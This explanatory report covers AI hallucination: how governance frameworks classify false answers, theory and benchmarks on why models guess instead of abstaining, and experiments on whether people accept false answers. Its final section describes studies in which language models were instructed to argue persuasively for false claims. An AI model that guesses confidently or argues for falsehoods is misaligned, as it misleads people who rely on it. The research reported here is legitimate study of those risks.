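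The suggested remedies differ by heading. Under human autonomy, they include holding people more accountable for their decisions, teaching them to use AI well, and "reliance drills", in which an employer checks whether staff depend too heavily on an AI system. A hospital that has given out a wrong dose could ask the developer for a better model, as the reliability section suggests, and also test whether its nurses depend too heavily on AI, as the autonomy section suggests. However, the report notes that people often delegate work to AI because it is convenient, so making them do without it gives up some of the benefit.

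The report's evidence is also much stronger for reliability than for autonomy. For reliability, it can cite documented harm to particular people. It calls the idea that many small losses of autonomy could add up to wider damage to society "highly speculative", and notes that researchers lack methods for detecting such combined effects. A policymaker who waits for strong evidence would therefore act on the harm to individuals but might never act on the wider damage.

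### Why the EU code names manipulation but not error

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, gives companies a way to comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's obligations are binding. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* is an online copy of the code's part on systemic risk, which independent experts drafted under a mandate from the European Commission. This part applies only to the most advanced models, and its chairs and vice-chairs assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 companies.

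A company that signs the code must always assess four "specified" risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of human control over a model; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The code describes harmful manipulation as "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. One fake article about a bank would probably not meet this definition, but a model that could write a different version for every saver in the country and answer each one's doubts in conversation would come much closer.

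The duties attached to a specified risk are substantial. The company must:

1. describe scenarios in which the harm could happen;
2. test the model and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be;
3. define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached;
4. decide, with a margin for error, whether the risk is acceptable;
5. hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary if the risk is not acceptable, and then add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

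The company must also justify its decision in a report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models, before it puts the model on the market.

The code gives much less weight to ordinary error. It lists a tendency to hallucinate or produce misinformation as a possible source of systemic risk, alongside discriminatory bias and unreliable performance. False content and threats to privacy are among the examples a company must draw on when it looks for further systemic risks. The company must therefore consider harms such as a wrong dose or a leaked address, but it may conclude that neither is a systemic risk. If it does identify a systemic risk, it must carry out the same assessment but has more freedom to choose how to measure the risk.

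The main obstacle is the code's criteria for systemic risk. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, be able to spread widely through the products built on a model, and be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Hallucination does not easily meet the last condition, because weak models hallucinate too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that such failures have generally become less likely as models have improved. In contrast, models seem to become more persuasive as they improve. The same report cites a study of 17 models in which each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training made a model about 1.8 percentage points more persuasive. A test based on advanced capabilities will therefore tend to cover manipulation but not error.

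One can object that harm from error also depends on how many answers a model gives. If an older model gets 10% of drug questions wrong and answers a million a month, it gives 100,000 wrong answers. A newer model that gets only 2% wrong but answers 20 million a month, because people trust it, gives 400,000. The code partly allows for this, since a risk that grows with a model's reach is more likely to count as systemic. But reach is only a contributing factor, while a link to advanced capabilities is essential. A company could reply that the newer model's errors result from its popularity and not from anything that only an advanced model can do.

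The list is short so that companies will examine a few extreme dangers thoroughly. A duty to treat every kind of wrong answer the same way would spread that effort thinly. The code is only one part of EU law, and it covers models, not the finished products built on them. A hospital's chatbot may fall under medical product rules, and a leaked address may fall under data protection law. The town's loss of trust has no such alternative, because no particular person could easily bring a claim for it.

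### OpenAI's removal of persuasion

Companies have their own frameworks for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. If a model reaches the "High" threshold for any of these, OpenAI must protect it against theft. For biological and chemical capabilities and for cybersecurity, it must also have safeguards in place before release. If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

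The framework deals only with "severe harm". For OpenAI this means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economy loses hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI explains that it set the bar this high so that the worst risks get enough attention, and that its other safety work deals with lesser harms. To join the tracked categories, a risk has to meet five criteria:

| Criterion | What it requires |
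|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can describe how the capability would lead to severe harm |
| Measurable | Tests can closely track the potential for that harm |
| Severe | The harm would reach the threshold |
| Net new | The outcome was not possible with the tools of 2021, at that scale, for that cost or by that kind of actor |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly undo it |

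The beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had four tracked categories of risk, including persuasion. The 2025 version no longer tracks persuasion, and does not list it among the five "research categories" that the company wants to study further. OpenAI said in its announcement that it would handle persuasion by other means, including its Model Spec (a document on how its models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations into misuse.

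One might use the criteria to defend this decision. Governments and fraudsters were already spreading convincing lies in 2021, so a flood of fake articles is not obviously new. The damage usually builds up slowly, and people can correct false stories. However, the "net new" criterion takes account of cost, and a model can write thousands of articles for very little money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* weakens this objection by noting that getting content in front of people often costs more than producing it, and that companies investigating AI-powered influence operations have found little sign that people widely shared the results. In experiments, though, AI systems are often at least as persuasive as non-experts.

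Fortune (2025) reported a mixed response. Some critics objected specifically to the removal of persuasion as a tracked category, and Shyam Krishna, an AI policy researcher, thought that OpenAI appeared to be "shifting its approach". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" because the new version no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (models trained further for a particular purpose). Overall, he was still glad that OpenAI had updated the framework.

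The most important practical difference is timing. A tracked category requires the company to measure a capability before release and to delay the model if the result is bad, whereas usage rules and investigations take effect mainly after customers have the model. Acting after release may be enough against a user who asks for one fake article, since the company can close the account. It would be a poor defence against a model that had become very good at changing people's minds, because many users would already have talked to it by the time investigators noticed.

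Google DeepMind made the opposite choice in 2025 and added harmful manipulation to its safety framework. The two companies may disagree about how much evidence of severe harm a risk needs before it can delay a release.

OpenAI still relies on its framework. In August 2026, it disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model called Astra. A high rate of wrong medical answers could not trigger a similar finding, because the framework has no category for such errors.

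In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit the EU code and a Californian law on advanced AI (OpenAI, 2026). Any company that follows the EU code must assess harmful manipulation and set measurable levels for it, even if the company's own framework doesn't track it. For companies that sign, the code therefore restores part of what OpenAI removed from its own list.

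No such outside list adds hallucination back. Companies mostly report hallucination in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's testing. Readers can use the results to compare models, but the Preparedness Framework does not make a model's release depend on them.

### The four cases compared

The table's classifications apply if nobody intended the wrong dose or the small errors, and if the fake article came from a single request by one user. The EU column covers only the code's chapter on systemic risk. In the OpenAI column, "not tracked" means the case falls outside the three tracked categories, so it would not delay a model under the framework. OpenAI may still deal with it in other ways.

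| Case | NIST guidance | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | EU code of practice | OpenAI framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug dose | Confabulation. Developers and users of the system may choose to act | Malfunction (reliability). Mainly a task for developers | Not a specified risk. The company must consider false content, but may find no systemic risk | Not tracked |
| Leaked true address | Data privacy. Action is voluntary | No close match. The nearest is reliability, where one example is an AI agent exposing a private image | Not a specified risk. The company must consider privacy, but may find no systemic risk | Not tracked |
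| Fake news article written on request | Information integrity, as disinformation. Action is voluntary | Misuse (influence and manipulation) | Too small on its own. The company must assess whether its model could enable manipulation on a large scale | Not tracked since April 2025. Usage rules and misuse investigations apply |
| Slow loss of trust from many small errors | Information integrity, as misinformation, the word that NIST has to remove from its general framework | Systemic risk (human autonomy). Tasks for employers and teachers as well as developers | Could be a risk to "society as a whole", but is hard to tie to advanced capabilities | Not tracked. It would have trouble meeting the "measurable" and "instantaneous or irremediable" criteria |

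## Why models state falsehoods and how often: theory and benchmarks

A chatbot can give a patient the wrong dose of a heart drug for several reasons. Its training text may have contained the wrong dose, or may have mentioned the right one too rarely for the model to learn it. Doctors may have changed the recommended dose since training ended. The chatbot may have agreed with a wrong dose that the patient suggested. Or the model may have guessed, because its developers used tests that reward guessing. Each cause needs a different fix, even though the patient sees the same answer in each case.

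### From training text to wrong answer

A pretrained model may repeat the factual errors in its training text, especially popular ones. Kalai and colleagues call this "garbage in, garbage out". Post-training removes some of these errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

Other errors come from what the training text leaves out. Spelling and grammar follow patterns, so a model can learn them from some sentences and apply them to others. Birthdays don't, so a model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's, however many it was trained on. That particular date has to appear in the training text.

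A model's knowledge also goes out of date, because its weights stop changing when training ends. If a health agency halves the recommended dose of a drug next month, a model trained this month will still tend to give the old dose, and may do so confidently because thousands of documents repeated it. Developers can train the model further on new facts, but Kalai and colleagues cite experiments by Zorik Gekhman and others in which such training lowered the rate of hallucination at first and later raised it. Developers can instead let the model search for current documents.

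A fourth cause is training that rewards agreement. *Machine Bullshit* found in experiments that training on people's judgements can make a model more indifferent to truth. One possible reason is that a rater who wrongly believes the dose is ten tablets may prefer an answer that agrees with her, and training on her preference then makes the model more likely to agree.

Preference training may also make models too confident. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, compared successive training stages of four open models. Moon measured overconfidence on multiple-choice questions as the average probability a model assigned to its chosen answer minus its accuracy. This gap was about nine percentage points larger after preference training than before. The comparison was observational and all four models were small, so it is only weak evidence about commercial systems.

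Some falsehoods have causes other than missing facts. In 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. The correct answer is 1. The model processes text in chunks such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out letter by letter and answered correctly. Unusual questions can also cause errors if they resemble familiar ones. For example, some models answer incorrectly when asked whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier.

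### Why generating is harder than recognising

Language models would make errors even if every sentence in their training text were true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*) by comparing the task of generating statements with the easier task of recognising valid ones.

Imagine a test in which half the statements come from the training text, all of it valid, and the other half are plausible errors picked at random. For each statement the question is "Is this valid?" Any language model can take this test, because its probabilities can serve as answers. A statement counts as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. The theorem is then:

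err ≥ 2 × err_valid − |V|/|E| − δ

Here *err* is the share of the model's output that is wrong, *err_valid* is the share of test statements that it misclassifies, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cut-off and their total probability in the training text.

The proof treats statements above and below the cut-off separately. Each false statement above it makes up at least 1/|E| of the model's output but only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so these statements add at least twice as much to the output error as to the test error. Below the cut-off, the misclassified statements are the valid ones that the model rates too low. A well-calibrated model gives the statements below the cut-off about as much total probability as the training text does. Each valid statement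 there gets at most 1/|E|, so together they get at most |V|/|E|, and the rest of that probability must go to errors.

A birthday example shows how tight the bound can be. Suppose a model knows nothing about a woman's birthday, never abstains and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability, 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the cut-off is 1/364. Every date's probability is below that, so the model classifies every date as invalid and δ is zero. It misclassifies only the true date, but that date makes up half the test, so *err_valid* is 1/2. By the theorem, at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, of the model's answers will be wrong. The actual share is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

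Pretraining tends to make δ small because it adjusts the model to fit the training text better. If the model gave too much or too little probability to the statements above the cut-off, scaling those probabilities down or up would improve the fit. A pretrained model that never erred on unlearnable facts would therefore have to be badly calibrated.

### Facts that appear only once

The theorem does not give the number of facts a model has failed to learn, so Kalai and colleagues estimate it with a method from Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species on her list. About one in five of the next birds she sees will probably be of a species not yet on her list. In the same way, the share of training facts that appear exactly once indicates how often users will ask about facts that never appeared.

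For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the resulting bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

*N* is the number of training examples, *s* is the share of them that state a fact appearing only once in the training set, and |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question. Suppose there are 100 million examples and 20% state a birthday that appears only once. The two middle terms are about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so a well-calibrated pretrained model will get at least 18% of birthdays wrong. With only a million examples, these terms total about 12 points, so the bound is much weaker for small training sets.

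Facts that appear only once in the training data matter because they indicate how many facts never appear in it. Models don't necessarily forget the facts that appear once. Carlini and colleagues showed that GPT-2 memorised some personal details that appeared in a single document.

The bound fits some of what users experience. Models rarely get capital cities wrong, and nearly all capitals appear many times in the training text. Later experiments by Miranda Miao and Michael Kearns largely support the link between hallucination, calibration and facts seen once. References to books and articles are harder to explain. Few should appear only once, because authors list their publications in several places, such as web pages and CVs, yet models are notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this is because neural networks store titles poorly compared with databases. These errors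 don't contradict the theorem, which gives only a minimum, but they mean that a low share of facts seen once doesn't guarantee accuracy.

### When a guess is worth making

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" about birthdays it has not learned. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have too little reason to do this thoroughly, because of how they grade models.

Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with probability *p* of being right therefore earns *p* points on average, while an abstention earns nothing. Guessing is the higher-scoring strategy even when *p* is 1/365. In 2025 Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give a little credit, but its grading instructions suggest that a fair answer containing hallucinations can score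 higher than admitting ignorance.

They propose to penalise errors and to state the penalty in the question. For a chosen threshold *t*, a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and an error costs t/(1 − t). The average score for answering is then:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. For *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3, so the average score is p − 3(1 − p), or 4p − 3. A model that is 80% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering. One that is 60% sure loses 0.6 and should abstain. At exactly 75% it makes no difference. (The 2025 preprint gives the penalty for this threshold as 2, which does not match its own formula. The *Nature* version has 3.)

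The choice of scoring rule can reverse the ranking of two models. Kalai and colleagues gave two OpenAI models the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark, without mentioning any penalty. The last three columns show the average score per question under different penalties, calculated from their results.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Errors cost 0 | Errors cost 1 | Errors cost 3 |
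|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 0.21 | −0.56 | −2.10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 0.16 | −0.05 | −0.46 |
| A model that always abstains | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

o4-mini scored higher than GPT-5-mini on ordinary accuracy, although it made more than three times as many errors. With any error penalty of 1 or more, it scored far lower. When the researchers told both models that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini stopped abstaining and came out slightly ahead, with 21.8% correct against 20.2%. Its lower accuracy had apparently come from abstaining rather than from knowing less.

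### Objections to the theory and the scoring rule

Kalai and colleagues argue that a model can always avoid hallucinating by abstaining, although many writers have concluded from arguments like these that hallucination is inevitable. They describe a trivial system that looks up a fixed list of questions in a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and answers "I don't know" to everything else. This system never hallucinates, but it is not much use. The theorem does not show how many good answers a developer must give up to avoid bad ones in a finished chatbot, because post-training can change the calibration on which the bound depends.

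Another concern is how the theory defines truth. *Innovation* (2026), which extends Kalai and Vempala's earlier version of the theory, points out that a "fact" in that version is anything the distribution of training documents can contain. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it makes a statement that is absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. Kalai and colleagues' newer version divides statements into valid ones and errors, but assumes that the training text contains no errors. An outdated drug dose breaks that assumption, even though it was correct when it was written. Kalai and colleagues say that one may expect more hallucinations when the text contains errors, but do not say how many more.

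The argument that grading encourages hallucination is about developers' incentives, and the evidence for it is indirect. Developers use benchmark scores to choose their data, designs and training methods, so rewarding guesses could well influence the models they produce. But nobody has shown that models would hallucinate less if the main leaderboards changed their rules. GPT-5-mini abstained on most SimpleQA questions even though accuracy is often the main figure reported for that test, so companies evidently respond to other pressures too. Some already publish scores that penalise errors, such as the "net score" in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which subtracts a point for each error.

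Stating a penalty also helps only if models act on it, and the models in Moon's experiments responded to the prompt's wording far more than to the stated threshold. He tested 12 versions of his four small models. At the 75% threshold, adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% made almost no difference. The models barely responded to the threshold even when Moon told them the probability that their answer was right.

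Larger models do better. The four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested in February 2026 abstained more as the confidence threshold rose. Yet at the 75% and 90% thresholds all four scored below zero, so each would have scored higher by never answering. This could be a failure of the method or a reason to use it, since ordinary accuracy would have hidden the overconfidence. A developer therefore cannot make a chatbot safe for medical questions just by writing "answer only if you are 90% sure" in its instructions.

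Kalai and colleagues also concede that users rarely state a threshold, and that a test without one is therefore closer to real use. A patient who asks about her heart drug, for example, expects the chatbot to recognise, without being told, that an error would be serious.

### What benchmarks count as false

TruthfulQA, which Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans released in 2021, was an early attempt to measure falsehood in language models. It consists of questions that many people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception, so it mainly tests for the first cause above, the repetition of human errors. It provides little evidence about how models handle obscure facts, because there are no popular misconceptions about them to repeat.

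SimpleQA followed in 2024, with short questions that each have a single answer, such as the years in which a particular politician was vice president. A grader marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reported that its early reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, left questions unattempted more often than its other models, perhaps because the extra reasoning steps could reveal when the models lacked the answer. Both benchmarks are now mostly of historical interest as measures of progress, but researchers still use SimpleQA to compare methods.

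Short questions are easy to grade, but people often ask for longer answers. Researchers can grade these by splitting them into separate claims and checking each one. If a model writes a biography of John Major with 20 claims and one is false, 95% of its claims are accurate, but Kalai and colleagues' theory counts the whole text as an error. The gap between these measures grows quickly as texts get longer. If each claim independently has a 98% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. A model can also raise its claim-level accuracy by padding the text with safe statements, such as that Major is British.

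A third kind of test supplies a document and checks whether the model's summary is faithful to it. The checker needs no outside knowledge, so these tests suit a hospital that wants accurate summaries of its own records. They don't detect errors in the document itself, so an accurate summary of an outdated leaflet would pass. Older automatic scores are unsuitable for this check because they count the words that a summary shares with a reference text, and "Take one tablet a day" shares most of its words with "Take ten tablets a day". *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models*, published in 2025, notes that such scores fail to capture factual consistency and that no widely accepted metric or dataset covers every aspect of hallucination.

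Some benchmarks also compare a model's reported confidence with how often it is correct. This measures calibration, which is useful to know but is not a hallucination rate. A model that always reported 0% confidence would be perfectly calibrated if all its answers were wrong, as Kalai and colleagues point out, and would have the worst possible calibration score if they were all right.

### Scores on short factual questions

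In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested the factual recall of four models from leading companies on the SimpleQA questions, first in the ordinary way and then with a simple check. For the check, a model answered each question twice and judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The table shows results from runs with no stated penalty for wrong answers. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores and could be off by a percentage point because of rounding.

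| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct with check | Wrong with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check cut Gemini's errors by about two-thirds but lowered its accuracy by ten points. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check for all four models. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest accuracy, but made fewer errors than GPT-5 or Grok 4 because it abstained on about a third of the questions. The researchers used default settings and did not equalise costs, so the results do not compare the companies fairly. The four companies or their rivals have since released stronger models.

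OpenAI ran the original SimpleQA tests without web browsing, so the scores reflected what the models had stored. With search, the same questions test whether a model can find a page and read it correctly. Many studies have found that search reduces hallucination, especially for obscure or recent facts. But it doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because when a model finds nothing useful, inventing an answer still scores higher on average than abstaining. Search also does little to help models count letters. A later section covers audits of public chatbots, which test the whole product, including any search.

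### Humanity's First Exam

By late 2026 the leading models could solve research problems in mathematics but still failed at some tasks that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google, measures how often this happens. It has 544 questions, grouped into 136 families of four closely related questions. The tasks include counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture, following a drawn arrow and editing a string of letters. The researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times, without search or other tools.

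Each family's score is the estimated chance that a model would answer all four questions correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The measure is strict because a single error in six tries lowers a question's score from 1 to 1/3, and the family's score is the product of its four questions' scores.

| Model | Correct on one try | All 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
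| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The five best models got 96% to 98% of answers right on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be consistent. The second figure matters more to a hospital that uses a model thousands of times a day.

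Models repeat some errors when asked the same question again. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.9% of the questions right at least once in four tries and 97.5% right all four times, so nearly all of its errors were on questions it got wrong every time. Comparing two answers from the same model would not reveal these errors. Asking a different company's model may not help either. In one family of four questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, while hardly any failed the other three.

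About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, which is a different problem from hallucinated birthdays. Extra reasoning did little to fix it, although it helped a great deal with text and symbols. Another 8% involved giving the familiar answer to an altered puzzle or accepting a false premise, which is closer to the causes above. Few of the wrong answers came with a warning. In the failures that Kelly and colleagues examined, Google's models expressed doubt or offered an alternative 14% of the time, OpenAI's 7% and Anthropic's 39%. The judge was an Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.2, but Anthropic's models also hedged most often, in 26% of their failures, when a Google model was the judge.

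The exam is harder than its name suggests because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed during design. Error rates are therefore higher than they would be on a random sample of easy questions. Four volunteers tried one question from each family, using only pen and paper, and got 90.8% right, even though the final exam included only questions that at least three of the four had solved. The best models therefore beat the average volunteer on a single try. No volunteer took the test of 16 answers, so we don't know whether people would be more consistent than the models.

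Kelly and colleagues count refusals as failures because every question is harmless and has an answer. This is reasonable for a task such as counting mugs, but it means that the exam, like most benchmarks, does not reward admitting uncertainty.

### Why error rates do not compare, and are not rates of harm

A model's error rate depends heavily on how researchers calculate it. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini answered 21% of all questions incorrectly, but 57% of the answers it gave were wrong. Either figure could be reported as its "hallucination rate". When the model was told in the prompt that errors carried no penalty, the share of wrong answers to the same questions rose to 77%. In an earlier run, which Kalai and colleagues described in 2025, GPT-5-thinking-mini got 26% wrong and abstained on 52%.

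Measured error rates also depend on the model's settings. On Humanity's First Exam, Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 8% of single answers wrong at its highest level of reasoning and 21% wrong at a low one. The choice of grader matters too. Moon compared an AI grader with a simple word-matching program, using 240 replies that he had also labelled by other means. The AI grader agreed with the labels on 97% of replies and the program on 84%. A difference of a few points between two models on two different tests may therefore reflect the questions, the prompt, the settings or the grader rather than the models.

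Even a well-measured error rate applies only to the questions tested, which are often chosen because they are difficult. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, the system card for an earlier 2026 model, warns that error rates on one set of deliberately hard tests of forbidden content do not represent average use. The same caution applies to tests of fact. For example, a 28% error rate for Gemini on SimpleQA does not mean that 28% of its answers to patients are wrong.

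Benchmarks also usually count every error equally, regardless of the harm it could cause. Kalai and colleagues contrast an invented meaning for an acronym with an invented weight limit for a lift, which could kill someone. How serious an error is also depends on the profession. A news editor, for example, might forgive a clumsy summary but not an invented quotation. CJR's *Journalists Need Their Own Benchmark Tests for AI Tools* (2025) argues that AI companies' tests do not measure what matters in a newsroom.

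Nor did any benchmark in this section have a reader who could have believed the wrong weight limit and put it on a sign.

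## Experiments on whether people believe false answers

Weidinger and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that a model that is right 99% of the time is more hazardous than one that is right half the time. Whether this is true depends on how much more people rely on the more accurate model. Researchers have since measured reliance by giving people false answers and recording whether they accept them.

### How much more would people have to rely on the better model?

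Suppose a share *e* of a model's answers are wrong, and users accept a share *r* of those wrong answers without checking. Then:

false beliefs per answer = e × r

This comes to 0.01 × r₁ for the model that is right 99% of the time and 0.50 × r₂ for the one that is right half the time. The better model therefore leaves more false beliefs per answer only if r₁ is more than 50 times r₂. Since r₁ cannot exceed 100%, users would have to accept fewer than 2% of the worse model's wrong answers. (The earlier invented example, with acceptance rates of 90% and 1%, met this condition.)

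People may also use the better model more often, or for more important questions. If *n* is the number of answers and *h* is the average harm from one false belief, the comparison becomes:

expected harm = n × e × r × h

Suppose the better model is wrong 1% of the time and the worse one 50%, and a woman would accept 90% of the better model's wrong answers and 55% of the worse one's. If she would ask the better model 60 questions a week but the worse one only one, she would gain about 0.54 false beliefs a week from the better model (60 × 0.01 × 0.9) and about 0.28 from the worse one (1 × 0.5 × 0.55). The better model would mislead her about twice as often, although it would also give her about 59 correct answers a week. A better model can also do harm by being used where the stakes are higher. No hospital would let a model that is wrong half the time suggest drug doses, so that model could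 not cause a wrong dose there.

A weaker version of the conjecture is that people are more likely to believe a given mistake if it comes from the better model. This requires only that r₁ be larger than r₂, which experiments can test directly.

### Learning from a model's record

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test, a set of four experiments reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. The questions were so hard that people scored about as well as they would have by guessing. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

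In most conditions the advisor was a language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular option and allowed to make false claims. In the first four conversations it argued for the correct option every time, half the time or never. In the fifth it always argued against the participant's answer, so the researchers could see how many people changed their minds. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

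| Experiment | People | Told the correct answers? | Switched after an always-right record | After a half-right record | After an always-wrong record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Final question was one they were unsure of | 123 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2. Same, without feedback | 128 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3. Final question was one they had confidently got right | 106 | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
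| 3. Same, without feedback | 97 | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4. Final question was one they were confident about | 140 | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |

The rows for experiments 3 and 4 include only people who talked with a language model. The researchers randomly assigned who received feedback in experiment 3, but not across experiments 1 and 2.

When people received feedback, an assistant with a perfect record was more persuasive than one that had been right half the time, by a factor of about 1.2 in the first experiment and 1.6 in the fourth. About half of these people heard a true final claim. Among those who heard a false one in the first experiment, 96% switched after a perfect record and 71% after a half-right record, though each group had fewer than 25 people. These results support the weaker version of the conjecture, but the ratios are far below 50. Even with a ratio of 1.6,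 the better model would do more harm only if heavier use and higher stakes together increased the harm by a factor of about 30.

Without feedback, the assistant's record made no detectable difference to how often people accepted its errors. If people accept both models' errors equally often, false beliefs per answer rise in proportion to the error rate, so the model that is wrong half the time produces 50 times as many as the one that is wrong 1% of the time.

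The experiments also cast doubt on the idea that people come to rely on a model more as they see it answer correctly. In the fourth experiment, the language model persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it in the first conversation, before it had any track record. After four correct answers the figure was 90%, an increase that chance could explain. Contrary to what Jones and colleagues had expected, participants mostly started with high trust and lost it when they saw the assistant fail.

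People rarely get such quick and clear feedback outside a laboratory. A driver with bad directions finds out within minutes, but someone who follows bad dietary advice may not see the effects for years, and may then be unable to tell whether the advice caused them. Jones and colleagues add that some questions, such as historical and political ones, may never get a decisive answer.

The participants could not stop using the assistant, so the experiments held fixed the number of answers they got from it. This matters for the conjecture because, in ordinary life, people who notice that a chatbot is often wrong can turn to another source, and would then get fewer answers from the worse model.

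### When knowing something helps

People should find a false answer harder to believe if they already know the subject. Jones and colleagues tested this by pooling the conversations in which the truth of the advisor's claim was independent of its record. The language models persuaded people of true claims 81% of the time and of false ones 71% of the time. This gap was about one percentage point among people who had been 50% confident in their first answer, and about 17 points among those who had been 90% confident. It came mainly from people who were confident and right, because they resisted the false claims best.

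This is worrying because people usually ask a chatbot about things they don't know. Jones and colleagues found that the protection was only partial even where it was strongest. In the third experiment, every participant in the final conversation had initially been right, with an average confidence of 95%. The models still talked 42% of them out of the correct answer in conversation. A message that stated the wrong option without any argument persuaded 17%.

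The models conceded the point in 8% of the conversations where they had to defend a falsehood, but in only one of 1,467 where they defended a truth. Nearly half of the concessions concerned one puzzle about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day, where the false option was hard to defend consistently. Pressing a chatbot for its reasoning may therefore expose some errors, especially in arithmetic. It is less likely to expose an error about an arbitrary fact, such as a birthday, because there is no reasoning to examine.

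Other research describes what people do when they miss an error. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an earlier study in which 77 people used a language model to solve a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip. The researchers had planted plausible misinformation in the model's answers. The participants who relied on the model most tended to copy whole paragraphs and skip understanding the task. Some hesitated over an error but accepted it anyway.

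Chatbots can also affect memory. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* describes work by Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues, which found that people were more likely to remember things that had not happened when a chatbot introduced small errors into a conversation. People check new claims partly against what they remember, so an altered memory could also make them less able to notice later errors.

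### Accurate arguments and inaccurate ones

A chatbot's ability to change minds is useful when the chatbot is right. In 2024 Thomas Costello and colleagues found that conversations with a language model reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. Startup Daily explains that this was surprising because believers have often researched their theory at length, and many distrust science and anyone outside their community. Ethan Porter, a misinformation researcher who was not involved in the study, thought the chatbot stood out from other remedies because its effect seemed so robust, according to a George Washington University notice.

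Costello's result shows that people do not simply ignore a chatbot that contradicts them, but it does not show that they were persuaded because the chatbot was right. Testing that requires having the same system argue for falsehoods, as Jones and colleagues did. In their experiment, true claims had a clear advantage over false ones only when people had been very confident of their first answer. But a reasoning puzzle is very different from a conspiracy theory, which may be part of someone's identity, so falsehoods might do better or worse when the subject is a conspiracy theory.

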